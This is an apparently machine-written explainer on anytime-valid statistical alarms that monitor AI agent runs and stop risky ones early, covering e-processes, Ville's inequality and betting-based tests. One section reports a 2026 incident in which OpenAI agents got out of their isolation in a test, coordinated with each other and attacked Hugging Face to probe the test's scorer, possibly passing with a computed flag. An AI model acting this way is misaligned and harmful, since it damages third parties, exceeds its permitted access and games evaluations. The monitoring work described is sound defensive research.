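# Anytime-valid alarms for stopping risky AI agent runs early

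## Why an agent has to be watched during the run, and why a simple threshold fails

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. An anytime-valid alarm is a statistical rule for stopping an agent before it finishes. After each action, the rule updates a measure of how bad the run looks, and it halts the agent or calls in a human once that measure exceeds a limit. The alarm is "anytime-valid" because the probability of stopping an acceptable run stays below a chosen level, however often the operator checks.

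A run, which many papers call a trajectory, consists of the user's request, every action, every observation and the final output. A step is one action and the observation the environment returns. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) writes the run up to step t as H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t), where o_0 is the request, and a_i and o_i are the action and observation at step i. The total number of steps, T, varies between runs and is unknown in advance.

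### What a check of the final answer misses

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to wait for its answer and grade that. But an answer can look fine even though something broke on the way to it, for instance when the agent retrieved the wrong document and then wrote a fluent summary of it. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, put the problem as an identity. Let A equal 1 if the system accepts the answer, V equal 1 if the answer is visibly wrong, and U equal 1 if an earlier step failed. If either kind of failure spoils the run, the rate of accepted failures is

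E[A·V] + E[A·(1 − V)·U].

A check on the final answer controls only the first term. The second term covers runs with a good-looking answer and a failure upstream, and it can be large unless upstream failures show up in the answer's score. In one experiment built from the SQuAD reading-comprehension questions, Opoku and Banahene made retrieval harder after setting the thresholds. A rule tuned on final-answer scores then accepted failures in 31.7% of runs, against a target of 8%. Rules that also scored the retrieval step accepted almost no failures, though they intervened more often. The experiment's design favours this outcome because failure includes retrieving a passage that does not support the answer, which is hard to detect from the final-answer score.

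An agent with access to real systems can also do damage before there is any answer to grade, and grading the answer later can't undo it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to its incident report.

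The time an alarm has to stop a run depends on how soon damage follows the first warning sign. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety monitors, marks two points in each harmful run: the earliest round with a clear and specific risk signal, and the first round in which harm happens or becomes unavoidable. The window for interrupting the run opens at the first point and closes one round before the second. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) works on a finer scale, scoring each proposed action before the agent executes it, so it can block even the first hazardous action. An alarm that waits to see an action's result can only prevent the steps that follow.

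An alarm also needs to be paired with an intervention, such as ending the run, asking a human, retrying a step or blocking an action. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation on the same benchmark, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Where risk scores come from

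To act in time, an alarm needs a risk score at every step, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how bad the step or the partial run looks. The score can use any signal that the operator can compute while the agent is running. The simplest signals are a tool's error flag, an invalid tool output, and a disagreement between two tools. For a retrieval step, Opoku and Banahene suggest one minus the confidence that the retrieved source supports the answer.

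Other scores need a second model. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade the run so far. Sadhuka and colleagues, for example, prompted Claude Haiku 3.5 after each tool call to estimate the probability that the run was on course to succeed. A process-reward model also grades the run, but it is trained to do so on examples with a label for each step. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) discusses an earlier model of this kind, Web-Shepherd, which is made for web navigation. Safeguard classifiers such as Llama Guard detect toxic or dangerous text. Many of these models output a probability that things are going well, which must be subtracted from 1 to get a risk score.

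Running a second model adds computation at every step, so researchers have looked for signals inside the agent's own model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce its next word. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that capturing the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request, not counting the probe's own computation. Using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words takes even less computation, but they carry less information. When Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions to maths problems, monitors that used a process-reward model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used word probabilities caught around half.

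The audited label is a later judgment of whether a step or a run went wrong, which none of these numbers can settle. It comes from a human reviewer, a known correct answer, a validation program or sometimes another model frozen for the purpose. The label arrives too late to steer the run, so it is used to set thresholds beforehand and to measure afterwards how well the alarm did.

An alarm is limited by the quality of the score it uses. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful outputs with a classifier trained to spot harm word by word on the dataset in question. With Llama Guard, on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, they never caught as many as 80%. An alarm also has to work with partial runs, which are harder to judge than complete ones. *HINTBench* (2026) reports a best average F1 of 80.34 on complete runs (F1 combines the share of flags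 that are right with the share of cases found, on a scale to 100). On runs cut off after the first risky action, mixed with an equal number of safe partial runs, the best model reached 64.43 and leaned strongly towards calling runs safe.

### Runs that fail and runs that do harm

An agent can fail its task without doing harm, for example by giving up on a spreadsheet. It can also do harm and still pass, as could have happened in the Hugging Face case. The agents' task was to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that they had broken into a target program, but they had worked out how to compute it without breaking in. They believed the scorer would catch this. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check and that the computed flag would have passed. If so, an agent that took part in the attack and then submitted its computed flag would have been recorded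 as a success.

Most work on early stopping predicts failure. Sadhuka and colleagues label a run by whether its final output is correct, and mention detecting harmful runs as a future application. *PrefixGuard* (2026) defines a catch as an alert on a failed run and a false alarm as an alert on a successful one. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* trains on the first critical error the agent does not correct.

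The terms "unsafe" and "risky" often cover ordinary errors as well as harm. Schirmer and colleagues use "unsafe" for both incorrect and harmful output, so a wrong answer to a maths problem counts as a safety violation. The risky runs in Opoku and Banahene's experiments are mostly runs with weak retrieval or wrong tool output. Some detectors do target harm in the ordinary sense. *DreamGuard* and *PASTABench* both define their targets by hazardous outcomes, and one of Gao's experiments labels runs by whether the agent carried out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output.

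The statistical methods work with either kind of label, but results for one kind do not carry over to the other. An alarm's catch rate on wrong answers doesn't show how well it would catch break-ins. Measuring that requires runs labeled for harm, and there are few real runs that involve serious harm.

### The terms of the test

An alarm is a hypothesis test repeated during the run. The null hypothesis, the claim it tests against, is usually that the run is acceptable. The label determines what "acceptable" means; for Sadhuka and colleagues, it means that the final output will be correct. A false alarm is one raised on a run for which the null hypothesis is true. The operator chooses the false-alarm level δ, which is the highest allowed probability of raising a false alarm at any point during a run.

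A monitor can avoid all false alarms by never firing, so it also needs power, which is the share of bad runs it catches. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the trouble and the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues instead measure it as the average fraction of the output already produced when a correct alarm sounds, which requires no label for where the trouble began.

A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only what has happened so far, such as "stop at the first step with a risk score above 0.8." The rule "stop at the step with the highest score in the run" doesn't give a stopping time, because no one can know which step that is until the run is over.

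### Checking after every step

Suppose an operator picks a threshold that only 5% of clean steps exceed and stops the agent whenever a score exceeds it. Each clean step then has a 95% chance of passing. If the steps are independent, a clean run of 20 steps gets through without a flag with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The rule wrongly stops the other 64%. In general, n independent checks with error rate p give a false-alarm probability for the whole run of

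1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, Gao's table puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 22.6% for 5 checks, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. With one check per step, it exceeds 99% over 100 steps. Analysts of online experiments call this problem "peeking".

Real steps are not independent. One bad retrieval can spoil everything after it, and a judge model that scores a run poorly at step 4 will probably do so again at step 5. Gao notes that if each of n steps has false-alarm probability p, and we assume nothing about dependence, the false-alarm probability for the run lies between p and the smaller of 1 and n·p. For 20 steps at 5%, that is 5% to 100%. The low end occurs when the same clean runs trigger the flag at every step, and the high end when each step flags different clean runs. The error rate on single steps therefore puts only very loose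 limits on the error rate of the run, and more single-step data will not narrow them.

One fix is to divide the false-flag budget among the steps. If a run has at most 20 steps, a false-flag rate of 0.25% per step keeps the chance of flagging a clean run at or below 5%, however the steps depend on each other. But this requires a cap on run length, and the threshold gets stricter as the cap rises. Even at 20 steps, the operator has to find a score that only one clean step in 400 exceeds, and a threshold that high misses many bad runs.

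### Why a calibrated score does not help

A simple threshold can fail even when the judge model's score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among all runs that receive the score s, a share s succeed. A run that scores 1% then has a 1% chance of success, so stopping every run that scores 1% or less might seem safe. Sadhuka and colleagues give a toy example in which a threshold on such a score fails even with only one check per run.

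In the example, the score is a probability of success, so low values are bad. It is 0.005 for 99% of runs and 0.5 for the remaining 1%. In 100,000 runs, 495 of the 99,000 low-scoring runs and 500 of the 1,000 high-scoring runs succeed, for a total of 995 successes. An operator who wants to discard at most 1% of successful runs, and so rejects every run scoring 0.01 or less, discards 495 of the 995, or about half.

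The example is extreme, since the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, but the same confusion arises in less extreme cases. Calibration concerns the chance of success given the score, while the false-alarm rate concerns the chance of a low score given success. Converting one to the other requires knowing how common success is and how the scores are distributed. The gap also appeared on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, where stopping runs whose raw verifier score fell below 0.4 discarded 60% of the successful ones, though the operator would have hoped for at most 40%.

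A score that ranks runs well can also fail as an alarm. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. Gao tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on the planted-instruction task, with ten attempts at each case. At a threshold set beforehand to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. This was a small test of one model against one type of attack, and it fell two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. A probe with a high AUROC can miss every bad case because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an alarm with a low false-alarm limit uses only the extreme end of the scores, where the worst-looking clean cases may score worse than the bad ones.

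What the operator wants to bound is the probability that the alarm ever sounds during an acceptable run, whose length is unknown when it starts:

P(the alarm sounds at some step t ≤ T | the run is acceptable) ≤ δ.

An anytime-valid alarm meets this condition by accumulating the evidence in a running statistic M_t that starts at 1. On acceptable runs, M_t does not grow on average (the supermartingale property), so it rarely reaches a high threshold at any point in the run.

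## The mathematics that lets an alarm be checked at every step

The bound on false alarms comes from a fact about gambling. In a fair game, a player who starts with 1 unit of money and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The running statistic M_t is the money of a gambler who bets at each step that the run is bad, at odds set by the null hypothesis that the run is acceptable. If the run is acceptable, the bets are fair or worse for the gambler, so M_t rarely grows large. A large M_t is therefore evidence that the run is not acceptable.

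Suppose a monitor marks every step as either flagged or clean, and that on acceptable runs each step has a 5% chance of a flag, whatever happened earlier. Before each step, the gambler puts all the money on a bet that multiplies it by 6 if the step gets a flag and by about 0.737 if it doesn't. On an acceptable run the average multiplier is

0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1,

so the game is fair. If acceptable runs in fact produce flags on only 3% of steps, the average multiplier drops to 0.895, and the gambler loses about a tenth of the money per step on average.

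### Martingales, supermartingales and e-processes

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value:

E[M_t | H_{t−1}] = M_{t−1}.

A supermartingale satisfies the same condition with ≤ in place of the equals sign. The gambler's money is a martingale when acceptable runs have flags on 5% of steps and a supermartingale when they have fewer. For an alarm, M_t must also start at 1 and never go below 0. The requirement that it never go below 0 rules out doubling the stake after every loss, a strategy that seems to beat a fair game but requires unlimited credit.

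To build such a process, the gambler chooses a payoff S_t before each step. S_t is the factor by which the money will change, and it depends on what the step turns out to be. It can't be negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value given the past is at most 1. The money after t steps is the product S_1 × S_2 × … × S_t. Since the gambler already knows M_{t−1} when step t begins,

E[M_t | H_{t−1}] = M_{t−1} · E[S_t | H_{t−1}] ≤ M_{t−1}.

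Each bet only has to be fair given the steps before it, so this result doesn't depend on how the steps are related, unlike the error rate of a per-step threshold.

In the flag game, every fair bet has the form

S_s = 1 + λ_s (x_s − 0.05),

where x_s is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean step. The bet size λ_s runs from 0, which leaves the money unchanged, to 20, which loses everything on a clean step. The bet above has λ_s = 5.26. The gambler may change the bet size at every step and may use anything learned from earlier steps to do so, but must fix λ_s before seeing step s. Statisticians call a quantity with this property predictable. A gambler who could look first would bet 5.26 on flagged steps and nothing on clean ones. The average multiplier on acceptable runs would then be 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25, and nearly every long run would end in an alarm.

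So far, acceptable runs have had only one probability distribution. A null hypothesis such as "the average step risk is at most α" allows many distributions, and M_t must be a supermartingale under all of them. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, point out that for some very broad null hypotheses, every process that meets this requirement stays constant or shrinks. One example is the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

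An e-process meets a weaker condition. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. One way to build one is to play a separate game against each distribution and report the smallest of the sums of money. Whichever distribution is true, the smallest sum can't exceed the sum from the game against that distribution, and that game is fair. Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, but an e-process may rise on average at a single step. Usage varies, and Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, apply the word only to supermartingales.

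### Ville's inequality

If M_t is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, then

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ at some step t) ≤ δ.

This is Ville's inequality, and it lets the operator use M_t as an alarm. The operator picks a false-alarm level δ and stops the run when M_t reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5% and 100 for δ = 1%.

Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, give a short proof that combines two older results. One is Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity X with a small average is rarely large. X is at least c whenever the event X ≥ c occurs, and at least 0 otherwise, so E[X] ≥ c · P(X ≥ c). Dividing by c gives

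P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X] / c.

The other is the optional stopping theorem, which says that no rule for quitting makes a fair or unfavourable game profitable. Let τ be a stopping time, let m be a fixed number of steps, and write τ∧m for whichever comes first. A gambler who quits at τ has, after m steps,

M_{τ∧m} = 1 + Σ_{s=1}^{m} 1{τ ≥ s} · (M_s − M_{s−1}).

The factor 1{τ ≥ s} equals 1 if the gambler is still playing at step s and 0 otherwise. The gambler knows its value before step s begins, because the decision to quit before step s depends only on earlier steps. Given the past, the expected value of each term in the sum is therefore either 0 or the expected gain from a bet that is fair or worse. Neither is positive, so E[M_{τ∧m}] ≤ 1.

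Now let τ be the first step at which M_t reaches 1/δ. If that happens by step m, the gambler has quit with at least 1/δ. If not, the gambler still has less than 1/δ. By Markov's inequality with c = 1/δ,

P(τ ≤ m) = P(M_{τ∧m} ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ · E[M_{τ∧m}] ≤ δ.

The right-hand side does not depend on m. As m increases, the event "M_t reaches the line by step m" grows into the event "M_t reaches the line at some step", so the probability of that event is also at most δ. The proof is shorter for an e-process, because its definition already includes the result of the optional stopping theorem.

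The operator therefore doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance, and may check the alarm after every step or end the run early for another reason, such as cost. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the threshold 1/δ also requires no calibration runs, provided that M_t is an exact e-process. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes alarms of the same form for a stream of interactions with a deployed model, where an alarm would indicate that the system's behaviour has changed.

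### A worked example

The multipliers 6 and 0.737 in the flag game come from a guess that steps in bad runs get flags 30% of the time. A flag is then 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely in a bad run as in an acceptable one, and a clean step is 0.70/0.95 = 0.737 times as likely. Statisticians call the product of these ratios, M_t, the likelihood ratio. Here is a run of six steps with δ = 5%, which puts the line at 20.

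| Step | Result | M_t after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.74 |
| 2 | clean | 0.54 |
| 3 | flag | 3.26 |
| 4 | flag | 19.5 |
| 5 | clean | 14.4 |
| 6 | flag | 86.4 |

The flags at steps 3 and 4 raise M_t to just below the alarm threshold, because the gambler had lost nearly half the money on the clean steps before them. Step 5 lowers M_t, and the alarm sounds at step 6. By then the sequence is 86 times as probable under the guess about bad runs as under the null hypothesis.

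Other bets would also be fair, but if the guess of 30% is right, this one makes the logarithm of the money grow fastest on average. The logarithm is the right thing to maximise because the multipliers compound. A gambler who maximised the expected amount of money would choose λ_s = 20, which multiplies the money by 20 on a flag and by 0 on a clean step. On a bad run the average multiplier would be 6, against 2.3 for the likelihood ratio. But 70% of bad runs begin with a clean step, and after that the gambler would have nothing left to bet, however many flags followed.

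Polson and colleagues show that for a line at b, the expected number of steps to an alarm is approximately (log b)/μ, where μ is the growth rate, the average amount that a step of a bad run adds to log M_t. In the flag game μ is 0.324 and log 20 is 3.00, so with a line at 20 an alarm takes about nine steps on average.

### From Ville and Wald to testing by betting

Jean Ville introduced these betting processes, which he called martingales, in his 1939 thesis on the foundations of probability, *Étude critique de la notion de collectif*. He called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin because a gambler who tries to bankrupt the casino is unlikely to succeed. Joseph Doob (1939), after whom the optional stopping theorem is now named, reviewed the book for the American Mathematical Society.

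Ville also proved a kind of converse. If an event has a probability below δ, there is a betting strategy whose money exceeds 1/δ whenever the event occurs. A false alarm can be such an event, so any alarm with a false-alarm probability below δ corresponds to some betting strategy, at least when the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution.

The likelihood ratio entered sequential testing through Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, a paper that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development also issued as a report. Wald's sequential probability ratio test has two lines. It rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio reaches the upper line and accepts it when the ratio reaches the lower one. If δ is the allowed false-alarm rate and β the allowed rate of misses, the usual approximate lines are

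(1 − β)/δ and β/(1 − δ).

With δ = 5% and β = 10%, Wald's approximate lines are at 18 and 0.105, so the test would stop the run in the table at step 4. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that the exact lines give the smallest expected number of observations for the chosen error rates. The approximate lines don't guarantee that minimum or the chosen error rates. For instance, Ville's inequality only limits the false alarm rate at a line of 18 to 1/18, or 5.6%, which is above the chosen 5%.

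The lower line can end monitoring of an agent too early. Eight clean steps at the start of a run would take the likelihood ratio below 0.105, and the test would accept the run as good and stop monitoring it, although the agent might do harm at step 9. Setting β to 0 removes the lower line and moves the upper one to 1/δ, the line in Ville's inequality. Darling and Robbins studied one-sided tests of this kind in the 1960s.

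According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas were a niche topic until around 2017, when several general methods appeared for null hypotheses that cover many distributions. The approach is now called "testing by betting". In Wald's test, the desired error rates fix the stopping rule in advance, but a gambler's money is valid evidence at any stopping time, so an analyst can decide along the way whether to continue.

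### Why the bound is loose, and how to tighten it

In the flag game, if runs last at most 20 steps, the alarm sounds on only 2.1% of acceptable runs, although Ville's inequality allows up to 5%. The alarm therefore misses some bad runs that a lower threshold would catch.

One cause is overshoot. M_t moves in jumps, so when it crosses the alarm line at 20, it usually lands above it. Flags on the first two steps, for example, take it from 1 to 36. In a fair game the expected amount of money is fixed at 1, and an alarm at 36 uses up as much of that as 1.8 alarms at exactly 20. The other cause is that some runs end before M_t reaches the line. A run that stops with M_t at 14 contributes to the expected value without producing an alarm.

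de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn this into exact bookkeeping. They start from the same sum as the optional stopping proof but keep the terms that the inequality throws away. For a line at b and a horizon of N steps,

1 = b · P(alarm by step N) + V + D + R.

V is the expected overshoot, counted as zero when there is no alarm. D is the expected amount lost on unfavourable bets before an alarm, which is zero for a martingale. R is the expected amount of money in runs that reach step N without an alarm. In the flag game, with b = 20 and N = 20, the identity is

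1 = 0.42 + 0.43 + 0 + 0.15.

Overshoot therefore accounts for most of the slack. When M_t is a likelihood ratio, R is also the probability of missing a bad run, if bad runs behave as the designer guessed. Here the alarm catches 85% of bad runs within 20 steps and misses 15%.

If the operator commits to a horizon of N steps, they can lower the line until the false-alarm probability within those steps reaches δ. In the flag game with a cap of 20 steps, the line can drop from 20 to 10. The false-alarm probability is then 4.96%, the alarm catches 90% of bad runs instead of 85%, and the run in the table stops at step 4. But the operator has to keep to the cap, because the false-alarm probability passes 5% by step 26 if monitoring continues.

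How much a lower line helps depends on how hard the bad runs are to detect. De la Peña and colleagues test whether a coin is fair or has a 60% chance of heads, using at most 150 tosses. Lowering the line from 20 to 13.15 raises the test's power from 64% to 71%. When the biased coin has a 90% chance of heads and the limit is 50 tosses, the power is already 99.96%, so a lower line adds almost nothing.

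The identity can also justify a lower line with no horizon, because the probability of an alarm after step N is at most R/b. In one example with exponentially distributed data, a line at 16 keeps false alarms at 5% however long the test runs, and reduces the average detection time from 121 observations to 113.

Both versions require much more knowledge than Ville's inequality does. The designer must calculate how M_t behaves on acceptable runs, and if the null hypothesis covers many distributions, the lower line has to work for all of them. Simulation can replace the calculation, but it introduces its own errors. In the 90% coin example, the correct line was 16.66, but counting alarms in two million simulated runs gave 14.29, which is too low to keep false alarms at 5%. An estimate based on the identity was correct in that simulation, though de la Peña and colleagues don't settle how often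 it would be.

Ramdas and Manole offer a repair that needs no such knowledge. If a run ends at step τ without an alarm, the operator draws a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if M_τ ≥ U/δ. A run that ended after step 5 in the table, with M_t at 14.4, would trigger an alarm with probability 14.4/20, or 72%. The false-alarm bound survives because the probability that U is at most δM_τ is the smaller of δM_τ and 1, so that

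P(M_τ ≥ U/δ) = E[min(δM_τ, 1)] ≤ δ · E[M_τ] ≤ δ.

The operator can use a random line only once, at the end. If the line were random from the start, the alarm would sound before the agent's first action whenever U was below δ, and those alarms alone would use up the entire false-alarm allowance.

Randomising recovers the money left in unfinished bets but does nothing about overshoot. In the 20-step flag game it raises the false-alarm probability from 2.1% to 2.9%, still well short of 5%. A more serious drawback for an agent is that the extra alarms come after the last action, so they can hold back a final answer but can't prevent damage during the run. Two runs with identical records may also get different verdicts, which would be hard to explain to a user.

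Fischer and Ramdas change the statistic so that it doesn't overshoot the threshold. For one-sided tests between two fully specified hypotheses, the modified test is never worse than the original.

### What the bound does not guarantee

Ville's inequality applies only to acceptable runs. It holds even for a gambler who never bets, or who bets on the wrong kind of trouble. If 10% of steps in bad runs get flags, instead of the 30% the designer assumed, log M_t falls by about 0.1 per step on average, even though flags are twice as common as they should be. With these multipliers, M_t tends to grow only if the flag rate is above about 15%.

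The bound also doesn't guarantee a fast alarm, and a long clean start makes an alarm slower. At the beginning of a run, two flags in a row are enough to reach the threshold. After 20 clean steps, M_t has fallen to 0.002, and reaching the threshold takes six flags in a row. An agent that goes wrong after a long period of good behavior therefore gets several extra steps before this alarm stops it.

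Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be wrong when bad runs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs are bad and each run has 20 steps, the flag alarm would stop about 85 bad runs and 209 acceptable ones.

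## Betting against the claim that step risk stays below a target

The flag game needed one number to describe acceptable runs, a limit of 5% on the share of flagged steps. An operator can set such a limit as a matter of policy, without any data. Let R_s be the loss on step s, from 0 if nothing went wrong to 1 if the step failed, and let the target risk α be the highest average step risk that counts as acceptable. The null hypothesis is

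E[R_s | H_{s−1}] ≤ α for every step s.

In words, whatever has happened so far in the run, the expected loss on the next step is at most α.

The false-alarm bound of an alarm that bets against this claim requires no examples of failed runs, no calibration runs and no theory of how agents fail. It holds however the steps depend on each other. New kinds of failure count as much as familiar ones if they show up in the loss. A manager or an auditor can understand and dispute the limit itself ("at most 8% of steps may fail"). Statisticians already monitor ordinary prediction models this way. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a test of whether a model's error rate in use exceeds its original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, with a false-alarm bound that holds for as long as the test runs.

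### The alarm in ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene bring this idea to agents. They call R_s − α the excess risk of a step and define the running statistic as

M_t = ∏_{s=1}^{t} exp{λ_s(R_s − α) − ψ_s(λ_s)}.

The operator fixes the bet size λ_s and the correction term ψ_s before seeing step s. The correction is necessary because the exponential rises more for a loss above α than it falls for a loss equally far below. If R_s averages exactly α but varies at all, exp{λ_s(R_s − α)} averages more than 1, so without the correction the game would favour the gambler.

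Their lemma is that M_t is a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. Their theorem then applies Ville's inequality to M_t. But they don't specify ψ_s, so the lemma assumes the property that the correction has to guarantee.

A standard result of Hoeffding's fills the gap. As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set it out, any random quantity X between 0 and 1 with mean μ satisfies

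E[exp{λ(X − μ) − λ²/8}] ≤ 1.

So ψ_s(λ_s) = λ_s²/8 works. If the true mean is below α, the factor only gets smaller, because λ_s is never negative. This completes the alarm:

M_t = ∏_{s=1}^{t} exp{λ_s(R_s − α) − λ_s²/8}.

The correction is safe but larger than necessary. It allows for a variance of 1/4, the maximum for a number between 0 and 1, which occurs when half the steps fail completely. If 8% of steps fail, the variance is only 0.074. With α = 0.08 and λ = 1.28, a failed step multiplies M_t by 2.65 and a clean step by 0.736. On a run that fails at exactly the permitted rate, the average multiplier is 0.89, so the gambler loses 11% of the money per step on average, whereas a smaller correction could make the game fair.

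### The same bet in a straight line

Replacing the exponential with a straight line removes the need for a correction. The factor becomes

S_s = 1 + λ_s(R_s − α), with 0 ≤ λ_s ≤ 1/α,

and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 because the expected value of R_s − α is at most 0. This is the flag game again, except that R_s may now take any value between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.08, δ = 0.05 and λ = 5, a clean step multiplies M_t by 1 − 5 × 0.08 = 0.6, a failed step multiplies it by 1 + 5 × 0.92 = 5.6, and a step with a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by 3.1. The alarm threshold is 1/δ = 20. Two failures at the start of a run raise M_t to 31.4 and set off the alarm. If the run starts with three clean steps instead, M_t falls to 0.216, and it then takes three failures in a row to set off the alarm, raising M_t to 1.21, 6.77 and 37.9.

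The linear form always does at least as well as the exponential one. For example, a linear bet with λ = 3.3 loses as much on a clean step as the Hoeffding bet above, but it multiplies the money by 4.04 on a failed step instead of 2.65. According to *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024), no procedure built from payoffs that average at most 1 under the null hypothesis gives strictly better guarantees than linear bets when the claim concerns the mean of a bounded quantity. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) extends the result to the one-sided claim used here, that the mean is at most some value. For every valid payoff, there is a linear bet that pays at least as much, whatever the loss.

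### How long the alarm takes

Suppose that a run goes wrong and a share q of its steps now fail outright. With the best constant bet, log M_t grows on average by

q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α))

per step. For q = 40% and α = 8% this is 0.387, reached at λ = 4.35, and λ = 5 comes close with 0.383. Dividing log 20 by the growth rate gives a delay of about 8 steps. Overshoot brings the true average for λ = 5 nearer to 10. The table gives the simple estimate, without the overshoot, for other failure rates.

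| Share of steps that fail | Best linear bet | Linear bet with λ = 5 | Best Hoeffding bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 111 steps | no upward trend | 306 steps |
| 25% | 23 steps | 63 steps | 52 steps |
| 40% | 8 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
| 60% | 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |

The false-alarm bound holds without a model of failure, but detecting a bad run quickly requires a guess at how often its steps fail. With λ = 5, M_t tends to shrink whenever fewer than about 23% of steps fail, even if the failure rate is nearly three times the permitted rate.

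Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe two ways to depend less on the guess. The gambler can set each bet from the losses on earlier steps, or split the starting money between several bet sizes and add up the results. The second method arguably goes back to Ville and Wald. With half the money on λ = 1 and half on λ = 5, the alarm takes about 137 steps to go off at a failure rate of 15%, while with λ = 5 alone the money would probably never reach the line. At a failure rate of 40%, splitting the money adds less than two steps.

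### Why one catastrophic step cannot set off the alarm

Suppose an agent works cleanly and then deletes a production database, a step with a loss of 1. The operator would like the alarm to sound at once, but with α = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, no valid factor can trigger it on that step.

To see why, consider a run in which each step fails with probability α and is otherwise clean. This run is acceptable, so the factor must average at most 1:

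α · S(1) + (1 − α) · S(0) ≤ 1,

where S(1) is the factor for a failed step and S(0) the factor for a clean one. Since S(0) can't be negative, S(1) is at most 1/α. For α = 0.08 that is 12.5, and the line is at 20. A clean start can't have raised M_t above 1, so the catastrophe can't take it above 12.5. In general, a single failure after a clean start can never trigger the alarm if δ is below α. The limit follows from the null hypothesis, which lets the first step of an acceptable run fail 8% of the time. An alarm that went off whenever this happened would already exceed its 5% allowance for false alarms.

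Even 12.5 cannot be reached in practice, because it requires a bet of λ = 1/α, which loses everything on the first clean step.

The remedy is a separate alarm for severe failures with a much smaller target. If R_s equals 1 only for an irreversible action and α is 0.1%, a single step can multiply M_t by up to 1,000. The gambler can then size every bet so that one catastrophe would lift M_t to exactly 20, and the money lasts for 51 clean steps. If this alarm runs beside the ordinary one, their false-alarm levels add up. The severe-failure alarm still reacts only after the irreversible action has happened.

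Whether α refers to steps or to runs also makes a large difference. Opoku and Banahene use the same α for the risk of accepting a whole failed run and for the alarm, and they let s count either steps or runs. If each step independently has an 8% chance of failing, about 57% of ten-step runs contain a failed step. An operator who wants 92% of ten-step runs to be free of failed steps needs a step target of about 0.8%.

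### The loss may be unknown while the agent runs

All of this assumes that R_s is available right after step s. Opoku and Banahene build the loss in their risk guarantee from audited labels, which may arrive only after the run. A validator can label some steps immediately, for example by checking that a tool returned well-formed output. But a person may need hours to decide whether a retrieved document supports a claim.

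If a validator can check only some of the steps, the gambler can skip the others. The false-alarm bound still holds as long as the choice of steps doesn't depend on how they turned out. But if the validator checks one step in ten at random, the 8-step delay grows to about 77 steps, which is longer than many runs.

Replacing the loss with the risk score changes the hypothesis under test. M_t then correctly measures evidence that the average *score* exceeds α, but this doesn't depend on whether steps fail. Suppose a judge model gives every harmless step a score of 0.2. With α = 0.08 and λ = 5, each of these steps multiplies M_t by 1.6, and the alarm stops a harmless run at step 7. A judge that scores every step 0.05 would never trigger the alarm, even if every step failed.

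The substitution is safe if the score does not overstate the risk on average, given the past:

E[score_s | H_{s−1}] ≤ E[R_s | H_{s−1}].

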